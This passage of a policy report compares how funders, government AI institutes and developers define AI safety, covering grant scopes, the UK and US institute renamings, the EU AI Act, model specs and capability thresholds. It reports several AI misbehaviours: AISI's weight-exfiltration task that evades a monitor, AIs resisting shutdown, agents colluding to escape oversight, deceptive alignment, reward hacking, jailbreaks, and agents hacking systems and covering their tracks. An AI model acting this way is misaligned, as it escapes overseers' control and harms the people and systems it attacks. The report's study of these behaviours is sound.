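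| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A main track, smaller tracks on freedom and fairness, and rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement | Individuals without a host organisation, and groups in countries hostile to the US | It describes its goal as survival and flourishing |
| Longview Philanthropy | Work against catastrophes from advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats | Its home page has no list of exclusions | Not on its home page, but in offers to donors |
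| Schmidt Sciences | Technical research on misalignment, on measuring and correcting it, and on overseeing very capable or interacting systems | Policy, most research on bias, watermarking, filters, and tests that need dangerous materials | For the failures it studies, in a programme called "trustworthy AI" |

Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* fund fits the catastrophic-risk view best. Its stated aims are to make a global catastrophe less likely and to prepare society for much more capable AI. Coefficient Giving also ran a call for AI governance proposals, which it opened under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and closed in January 2026. The call covered six areas, including law, international agreements and AI company policies, but every proposal had to bear on catastrophic risk. Good applications could also reach more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear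 about such grants, so this requirement also affected which applications those donors saw.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 technical research areas. In many of them, one team tries to make a model behave reliably and another looks for inputs that break it. Others concern models that might hide what they can do or pretend to share their trainers' goals. Staff admitted that they had favoured areas their evaluators knew, and that the list wasn't meant to be an objective account of the most important research. They also set a high bar for some of the more speculative work, including entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems. The scope therefore reflected both a view about catastrophe and what the staff felt able to judge.

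Schmidt Sciences only partly fits this view. Its reviewers ask whether a project could meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI, but applicants don't have to mention extinction. The failures that interest the foundation include flattery of users, which few people would call a catastrophe. Its exclusions are mostly about method. Besides work on bias and policy, it rejects one-off attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, unless they help explain why models are fragile.

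The Survival and Flourishing Fund has concentrated on AI, which received roughly 85% of its 2025 money according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Its 2026 call offers $10 million to $20 million in the main track and $2 million to $4 million in each of five smaller tracks and rounds, including a climate round open to work that doesn't involve AI. The fund also gives some influence to people who reject the narrow definition of safety. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, whose review argued for a pluralistic idea of safety, among the evaluators on the Fairness Track.

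Longview Philanthropy's meaning of "AI safety" is the hardest to determine. Between December 2024 and September 2025, its *Frontier AI Fund* paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations for research, engineering, communications, advocacy and other work. Longview sends its full reports only to donors and prospective donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects, and outsiders can't check what it declines. It does use the term when recruiting donors, offering them advice on giving to "AI safety projects".

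### What the funders disagree about

Funders who accept the catastrophic-risk view still have to decide how catastrophes are likely to happen and what would stop them. Schmidt Sciences funds science but not policy work. Coefficient Giving funds both, and Longview also funds advocacy on how governments should regulate frontier AI. A foundation will prefer to fund only science if it thinks the main obstacle is ignorance about how models work, but will prefer to fund policy work too if it thinks companies would ignore the science unless the law made them use it.

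Funders also differ in how much they emphasize slowing AI down versus steering it. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities, alongside constructive uses of AI such as healthcare. His fund's round on human enhancement has a different aim, to help people keep pace with AI. Coefficient Giving mostly writes about managing development responsibly, but in its governance call it also welcomed work on "red lines" that AI companies would agree not to cross.

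These programmes differ in how much attention they give to misuse. Longview Philanthropy gives it as the only example of an AI danger when describing its grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's technical call was mostly about misaligned models, although it included research on making models forget dangerous knowledge, such as parts of virology. Schmidt Sciences won't fund tests of dangerous capabilities that require a security clearance, which excludes some of the most direct research on weapons.

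AI welfare, meaning the possible interests of AI systems themselves, fits the definition badly because the harm would fall on the AI and so wouldn't be a harm from AI in the usual sense. Longview Philanthropy handles this with a separate Digital Sentience Fund, which it offers to large donors alongside the Frontier AI Fund, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, lists AI welfare as a priority alongside preventing misuse and helping advanced AI systems to cooperate.

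Macroscopic wants AI systems to cooperate with each other, but other funders see such cooperation as a possible threat. Open Philanthropy wanted experiments on whether misaligned AIs could work together to escape human oversight. Schmidt Sciences takes both positions, asking how to detect agents that collude against their overseers and how to build systems of identity and reputation that would let honest agents trust each other.

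### The people already harmed

Critics object that this scope is based on speculation and neglects people whom AI is harming now. Nelson argues that American policy should cover harms such as damage to young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and algorithmic surveillance of workers.

The criticism that this view is speculative is partly out of date. Schmidt Sciences points to flattery, deception and the exploitation of loopholes in models that people already use, and Open Philanthropy noted in 2025 that AIs sometimes act strategically to avoid being shut down or retrained. It is still uncertain whether such failures will grow into a disaster as models become more powerful. A funder who waited for proof would have to wait until the disaster happened, but a forecast is a much less certain basis for a grant than harm that has already occurred, such as a worker losing a job.

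Supporters of the narrow scope can reply, with some justification, that they don't have to fund everything because other funders cover present harms. Canada, Britain and Singapore have all put public money into research on bias. Coefficient Giving itself has a separate call for AI's effects that fall short of catastrophe, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), which offers $10 million to $30 million. Its examples include helping regulators in poorer countries oversee automated hiring.

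A study like the Canadian hiring audit could still be a poor fit for these programmes. It would fail the governance call's test of relevance to catastrophe. The health and wellbeing call is open to work in rich countries, but it is about a world that AI has drastically changed, and Coefficient Giving has little interest in academic papers without public communication or policy work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track might take the audit, although the track is mainly about using AI to "empower the disempowered". CIFAR's programme suited it best but offered no more than C$70,000 a year, while first grants in the governance call were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. An audit costs far less than a new organisation, so small grants don't prove that this kind of work is neglected, though it could be neglected even with this many programmes.

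A better test would be for funders to record which applications they reject only because of scope, and check two years later how many found money elsewhere. They would need to compare these with proposals on catastrophic risk that reviewers rated equally highly, because proposals may also go unfunded because they are weak. They would also have to survey researchers, since people who see that their topic is excluded often don't apply. A simpler check is whether equally rated proposals on bias and on alignment succeed equally often in calls that accept both, such as Singapore's. The reply would be wrong if good proposals on present harms regularly went unfunded while equally good ones on catastrophic risk found money.

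## The government view: safety as security, testing and standards

The British and American AI institutes now mostly take the view that government's job is to test AI for security threats such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Both started with "safety" in their names and have since dropped it. The British government told its institute to leave bias to other parts of the same ministry, much as a private funder can turn down a study of biased hiring because somebody else pays for such work.

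### The first institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, the month Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that concentrated on the most advanced systems. They had no power to regulate, so they couldn't stop a model's release. Their main job was evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do, such as whether it can help someone attack a computer network. The results could inform a law or a company's decision.

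DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for the British institute's early tests. The first was capabilities that could help a malicious person, for example in cybercrime, chemistry or large-scale disinformation. The second was "societal impacts", which included privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The third was how well a system's safeguards worked, and the fourth was whether a model might escape human control by deceiving its operators or copying itself. DSIT also suggested that staff might build tools to search training data for bias.

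This was already wider than the summit's agenda. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government focused on misuse and loss of control, and considered bias, misinformation and mass automation better handled elsewhere. British officials therefore had both a broad and a narrow idea of AI safety at about the same time, and later ministers could cite either as a precedent.

By 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, some analysts thought the institutes were too specialised and might neglect fairness and bias, while others worried about national competitiveness and innovation. The UK and US governments have since moved away from fairness, and the US government has moved a long way towards competitiveness.

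### What Britain took out

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The government also stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

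Kyle gave several reasons for the change. He said that keeping citizens safe is the main job of any government, and the press release added that public confidence in AI would encourage people to use it and so help the economy grow. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expects of such an organisation, though he cited no survey to support this. He also wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. This last reason is the strongest, because the institute's own tests could confirm it.

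Kyle also maintained that the work would stay the same. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". That seems inconsistent with the 2023 plan, which listed discrimination and biased outputs among the first things to test. The plan doesn't show which tests were run, and the team may have spent little time on bias. But after February 2025, anyone who wanted the institute to study bias could no longer cite the plan in support.

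The ministry still worked on bias. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which backed the British project on AI in recruitment, and to work on "AI assurance", meaning ways to check that systems are fit to adopt. A British version of the imaginary hiring audit would therefore have belonged in another of the ministry's programmes. Kyle didn't say how much money either programme had, so it is hard to tell whether the exclusion left a gap in funding.

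The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that critics, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, were worried about a pivot from safety to national security. AI Now (2025) was more concerned about the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. It argued that frontier models have security weaknesses and can therefore endanger national security when governments use them for defence. If so, an institute that tests only what criminals and hostile states could do with a model would miss part of the threat.

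The renaming did not remove the possibility that AI systems might themselves cause harm. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on risks that come from models as well as from malicious users. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, written under the new name, lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning research that can serve good or harmful ends
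- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation

AISI's tests for criminal misuse are fairly simple. AISI and its government partners wrote questions that ask for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded the questions to make a large set, then put them to various models. Another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. If a model gives many substantial answers, its training to refuse such requests is weak.

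In its work on autonomous systems, AISI built 50 tasks that test the smaller abilities involved in self-replication. In one, a model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. Staff decide what to test by mapping how control could fail, using fault trees and other methods from nuclear power and aviation. A safety engineer like Habli would recognise much of this "security" research as safety work.

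### Where safety ends and security begins

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent. They use "AI safety" for unintended harm, such as a model giving wrong medical advice because of flaws in its training data, and "AI security" for deliberate attacks, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the line is noisy, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something changed on the way. This doesn't protect them from an attacker, Eve, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To detect Eve's changes, they need a code calculated from both the message and a secret key that only Alice and Bob have. The failure is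 an altered message in both cases, but the remedy depends on whether someone is causing it deliberately.

Lin and colleagues think a clear boundary would help funding agencies and foundations decide what to fund. It would at least help them choose reviewers, since an expert in cryptography may know little about biased medical software. The two kinds of problem still overlap. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, and an unintended bias can help someone spread disinformation.

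Governments don't divide AI problems by intent. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, bias and loss of human control are both safety problems, yet AISI has kept loss of control and dropped bias. Lin and colleagues define a security problem as an attack on an AI system, which doesn't cover all misuse. Someone who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards is attacking the model, but someone who gets help with embezzlement from a model that complies without being tricked is attacking only the targeted company.

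"Security" in a government remit is closer to national security and protection from crime. Whether a harm falls within it depends on how severe the harm would be and whether the state is well placed to deal with it. A good argument for dividing the work this way is that, as DSIT pointed out in 2023, only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university that can audit a hiring model can't easily check a chatbot's answers against classified research on weapons. But like some of Schmidt Sciences' exclusions, this remit divides up the work without settling what counts as AI safety.

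### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute began with $10 million and about a dozen staff. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* was more openly political than the British announcement. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

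National security nevertheless stayed at the centre of the testing. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus on demonstrable risks favours dangers that testers can show in a model today over those forecast for later. The list doesn't mention bias, although a difference in how a model ranks men and women is also easy to demonstrate, but "such as" leaves some room for other subjects.

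Much of CAISI's remit is about competition. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) in adversaries' products. It would also oppose foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help the United States dominate international standards.

The emphasis was similar in March 2026, when NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the centre, listed five focus areas. The first two were the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad, and another was tracking competition with China. Only the other two, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries, clearly fit the security view. An executive order in June (Federal Register, 2026) likewise made it US policy to promote AI "innovation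 and security".

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes almost the same tasks that Lutnick announced and gives the same three examples of risk, but with "SI" in place of "AI".

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, examines whether the centre can do all this. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

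Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

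CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began to ask why. The centre still publishes guidance on how to test models, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", roughly how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

The centre has at least secured access to models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The government had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

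### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

CAISSI's latest name comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their websites, reports and policy documents. Trump explained the change by saying that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful," according to MeriTalk. A White House fact sheet added that the old term implied a mere imitation of human intelligence. Agencies don't have to revise existing regulations, contracts or grants.

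The order does not change what the law covers. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that the new term has the same statutory definition as AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A simple program that scores job applicants probably qualifies, so it would now be called super intelligence in federal documents. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human.

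The order also gave the president's assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition and say whether it should replace the existing one. No proposal seems to have become public by early December 2026, though Kratsios could have submitted one privately. The statutory definition will stand until Congress changes it.

The lawyers expect the near-term effects to be mostly administrative, with more confusion later if state laws and industry standards keep the old term. People who search grant records may notice the effects sooner. The National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of AI research, now describes that work on a page called *Super Intelligence*. Searches for "superintelligence" will increasingly return ordinary machine learning projects, and searches for "AI" could miss new federal programmes.

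### A network for measurement

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

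The members still agreed to work together on rigorous ways of testing advanced AI and to exchange what they learn, and they later published a list of shared testing practices. This is close to the network's earlier work. A likely reason for the new name is that "measurement" is easier to agree on, though the British government did not give this reason. Both officials who dislike the word "safety" and those who think AI might kill everyone can support better tests.

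The drawback of such a neutral word is that it leaves the purpose unspecified. The members could agree on how many times to repeat a test and how to report uncertainty, but still disagree about whether to test for weapons knowledge or bias.

### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union still uses both "safety" and "security", and attaches legal duties to them. Its AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" for dangers that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely, including serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

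In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that helps developers show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The list is close to AISI's, but because the legal definition also mentions fundamental rights, developers may have to consider other risks.

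The Act separately classes AI systems that rank job applicants as "high-risk", whatever their size, and requires their developers to examine the training data for bias. The EU therefore regulates what the hiring audit would study under the same law as weapons risks, but in a different category. Araujo and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office, like the first institutes, has a unit for AI safety and carries out evaluations, but has a much stronger mandate because it is also a regulator.

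Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so renaming an institute from one to the other would change only its translated name. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers flaws in the technology itself, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society. Its listed risks include bias, cyberattack, access to weapons knowledge and loss of human control. They also include the spread of harmful information, which in China is partly a matter of political control, so the English word "safety" can make the framework sound more familiar than it is. The framework is guidance and, unlike the EU's law, isn't legally binding.

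| Government text | Weapons and cyberattack | Loss of human control | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| British plan, 2023 | Included | Included | Included, under societal impacts |
| AISI since February 2025 | Included | Included, under autonomous systems | Left to other programmes |
| CAISSI's remit | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | Included | Included | Not one of the four named risks, but the AI Act covers it in uses such as recruitment |
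| Chinese framework, 2025 | Included | Included | Included |

### Did the new names change the work?

One reading is that the names changed for political reasons and the work continued as before. AISI's activities fit this reading fairly well. Its website still lists alignment and the control of systems that may be misaligned among its research areas, and it funds outside alignment research through its Alignment Project. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT calls AISI the world's leading government capability for "AI safety and security research" and credits it with testing more than 30 advanced models. That DSIT still presented this work as an achievement a year later suggests it had not given up on safety.

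On the other reading, the new names changed what governments test. Britain added a criminal misuse team and dropped bias from its work. In the United States, the centre has published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which fits its duty to watch foreign competitors. These changes are real, but the British ones are peripheral to the programme. A count of tests by subject before and after each renaming would be better evidence, but AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims because its work is too sensitive.

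Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030. In its later research plans, DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million. If it spread that sum evenly over those four years, the institute's yearly budget would rise by half.

Recent events explain the increase in British funding at least as well as the use of the word "security" instead of "safety", and the government would probably have spent more after such a year whatever it called the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. One OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards and hacked an Australian government website. Two days before the British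 announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in a widely used programming language.

The label may have had more influence on what the new money is for. The "AI Security" section of HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) stresses cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, but described that money as preparation for economic change. British researchers who study AI's social effects may be more likely to find funding in programmes without "security" in the title.

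The American centre's budget, by contrast, is still $10 million, as it was under the name "safety", so neither new name brought it more money. But the 2025 change gave it duties in trade, diplomacy and tracking foreign AI. If it pays for those out of the same $10 million, it has less to spend on testing for dangers. The 2025 change matters more than the switch to "super intelligence", and the loss of two directors and the halt to its reports on particular models probably matter more than either.

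The centre has also returned to loss of control, a subject that its remit doesn't mention. In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. The agencies say developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, and confirm that they have contained the agent before they put it back into use. They adapted this advice from frameworks for handling cybersecurity incidents, but the British government was already calling loss of control a safety risk in 2023.

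## The developer view: safety as a property of products and release decisions

The British and American testing centres can examine a new AI model, but they can't stop a company from releasing it. The company makes that decision, so it needs a definition of safety that its staff can apply to a particular model before launch. Developers therefore tend to treat safety as a property of a product. This is close to the engineering view, except that the developer usually also decides how much risk is acceptable.

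### Three jobs called safety

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and somebody might ask it how to make a nerve agent. The staff who write the rules for its behaviour want it to refuse. The staff who test for dangerous capabilities want to know whether it could give real help if someone tricked it into answering. If it could, the company may add stronger safeguards before release. Alignment researchers want to know whether the model would still refuse in a situation its trainers never thought of.

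These people can judge the safety of the same model differently. A chatbot that has little knowledge of chemistry poses little danger even if it never refuses a question, while one with a lot of knowledge may refuse in every test but still answer after a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. When a company announces that a model is "safer", it could mean that the model gives fewer bad answers, that its safeguards are harder to break, or that researchers understand it better. The difference matters to outside funders because some, such as Schmidt Sciences, will fund alignment research but not a better filter.

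### How companies present safety to the public

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), presented at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. The researchers used Google to search the companies' websites for seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They collected the top 25 results for each company, excluding irrelevant and duplicate pages, for a total of 75 documents: 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and nine help or research documents. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents were for business customers.

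They used critical discourse analysis, which means studying how language makes someone's power look natural or legitimate. The first author read a random subset of the documents and drafted a list of codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", then revised it with the second author. Both independently coded five more documents per company, then revised the list again and repeated the exercise. The first author then coded all the documents. Another set of codes covered style and strategy, including metaphors. Finally, the team compared the codes across documents and looked for what the companies had left out.

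De and colleagues found that the companies say they share responsibility for safety with users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who would face consequences if a model harmed someone. The companies present themselves as the natural experts and describe safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it releases models gradually and improves them afterwards partly because "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The researchers think this emphasis on unpredictability gives the companies leeway when something goes wrong.

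The companies also compare AI with dangerous industries. Anthropic cited the radiation monitors at nuclear power stations and the test flights of new aircraft. But aircraft manufacturers need a regulator to certify their designs as airworthy.

The finding about accountability is the most useful here because it concerns something specific that readers can look for in later documents. The finding that companies talk a lot about responsibility is weaker, since "responsibility" was one of the search terms. De and colleagues illustrate their themes with quotations rather than counts, and acknowledge that another reader might interpret the texts differently. They had no internal documents, so they can't show how the companies decide what to release.

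Some of their quotations support the charge of resisting oversight better than others. They cite Anthropic's wish for regulation to be "as surgical as possible", but the same document urged governments to act promptly, which looks more like a request for narrow regulation than for none. Google's position on liability is better evidence, because it advised governments to change the general liability rules only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing.

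### Rules for what a model may do

De and colleagues finished collecting documents in July 2025, and two companies have since published important new ones. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

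Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The company sets the outer boundaries, businesses that build on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the document's examples, in which a person is comparing job offers. The model may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. This example is mostly about being helpful, and much of the document likewise goes beyond preventing harm.

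In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found the red lines unchanged. The principle that a model should control and disclose the side effects of its actions has moved from the level that only OpenAI can set to one that users can override. This may make little practical difference, but it treats side effects more as a customer preference than as fixed safety policy.

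Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had changed its list of things that can go wrong. OpenAI used to distinguish misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task. It now groups both as failures that originate with the model, and lists that category beside harmful instructions and manipulation by third parties. This simplification makes sense for a company deciding whether to ship a product, since the product failed either way. But it removes the most important distinction for someone who uses "alignment" in Krueger's original sense, because a more capable model should make fewer errors but is more dangerous if its goals are wrong.

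Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the 37-page document has "a single overriding objective: that humans must retain meaningful control over AI". Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and planned to publish a revised version by the end of the year that would guide development from 2027. It had not used the draft to train its current models.

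The draft includes limits that neither users nor business customers could switch off. Origo's *A Microsoft meghúzta a vörös vonalat* (2026) lists help with weapons, working tools for cyberattacks, sexual images of children, mass surveillance and coordinated disinformation. Microsoft also rules out sexually explicit material and romantic role-play. Few funders, however they define safety, would pay for research on preventing romantic role-play between consenting adults and a chatbot. A company has other reasons to forbid such uses, such as its reputation and the kind of product it wants to sell, and its list of limits doesn't separate those reasons from safety.

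Other rules in the draft concern control. Microsoft's models must not make it harder for people to stop or redirect them, hide their activity from overseers, set their own goals, or restart work on their own after finishing a task. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that any breach of the code would count as a failure. A model that completed its task by breaking a rule would therefore have failed.

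Microsoft has started its testing with 15 behaviours, each broken into smaller traits that an evaluator can score. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the steps it has already completed. Microsoft acknowledges that the behaviours it wants can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure effects on human wellbeing.

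### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Besides setting rules for which requests a model should refuse, a company can set capability thresholds, which determine what the company itself must do if the model could cause serious damage by complying. The company names a dangerous ability in advance and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or hold back the release.

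Anthropic's documents in the CHI study describe "Red Line Capabilities" and a scale of AI Safety Levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic said it was prioritising tests of a model's ability to significantly help people, whether experts or not, to create such a threat, and of its ability to design new and more harmful threats. Anthropic also developed "Constitutional Classifiers", a defence against jailbreaks that work on many different requests.

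OpenAI calls its approach "preparedness", and Google DeepMind has the framework whose use of safety cases Khlaaf and West criticised. These schemes come closer than anything else in the industry to the catastrophic-risk view, because they focus on a few very severe harms. Under them, safety also depends on what a model can do, so safeguards that are adequate for this year's model might be inadequate for the next one.

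A threshold works best for harms that become possible only when a model is good enough at something. Bias can occur at any level of ability, since a weak model can rank job applicants just as unfairly as a strong one. The Canadian pair's hiring audit could therefore find serious discrimination without affecting any weapons threshold. Google lists the amplification of bias among AI's risks, so the companies haven't excluded the subject, but they would have to address it through other rules and tests.

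Microsoft's draft contains a different kind of limit. According to Origo, Microsoft's position is that people should stop developing an AI technology if it won't stay under human control. This would be a much stronger commitment than adding a safeguard, but Microsoft would need a way to tell when it applied.

### Alignment inside the companies

A model may not follow the rules its developer writes for it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and that the company is exploring training methods to help them learn the spec's principles. Research on such methods is part of what the companies mean by alignment.

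Google's documents illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot that is told to remove visible dirt as fast as possible and hides it under the carpet. This meets the stated objective but defeats its purpose. Google also discusses *deceptive alignment*, in which a system recognises that its instructions conflict with its own aims and deliberately bypasses the safeguards. More tests of the finished product might not reveal this, because such a system could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

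The companies disagree about what a well-aligned model would be like. OpenAI relies on principles for action and an order of authority, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude puts more weight on character and virtue, as Mowshowitz points out. Microsoft emphasises obedience to human control, asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. Anthropic, by contrast, calls itself "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status. So even a grant for "alignment research at AI companies" would not specify which of these models the researchers should try to build.

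### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

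The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have controls "to ensure that their technology behaves as intended". They committed their companies to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
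- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the system and receives the reports

The harms they named are mostly those that the British and American testing centres emphasise. Companies are to monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and make sure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The list doesn't include bias or harms to young people, though "areas like" leaves room for additions.

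As a general standard, "behaves as intended" is narrower than freedom from unacceptable harm. If a developer intends a hiring model to copy an employer's past decisions, and the employer has always preferred men, the model may behave as intended when it ranks women lower. Khlaaf and West identified this gap when they complained about developers using "safety" to mean alignment.

The clause on hacking addresses a problem that had already occurred in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the hack "a warning shot". It happened during testing, so a safety check made only when deciding whether to release a model would have come too late. The signatories partly addressed this by including training as well as deployment.

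### When the maker is also the examiner

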